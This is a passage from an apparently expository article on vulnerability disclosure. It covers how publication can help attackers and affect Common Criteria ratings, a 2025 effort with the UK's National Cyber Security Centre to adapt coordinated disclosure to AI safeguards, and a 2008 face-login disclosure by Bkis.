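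Publication also helps attackers, and under Common Criteria's grading it can lower the rating of every product with the same weakness. Software security partly addresses this through coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and allows time for a fix before publishing. In September 2025, the institute and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre explored how to adapt this to AI safeguards. The delay does not guarantee a fix. Bkis gave the three laptop makers 18 days in 2008, and they were still selling face login when it published.
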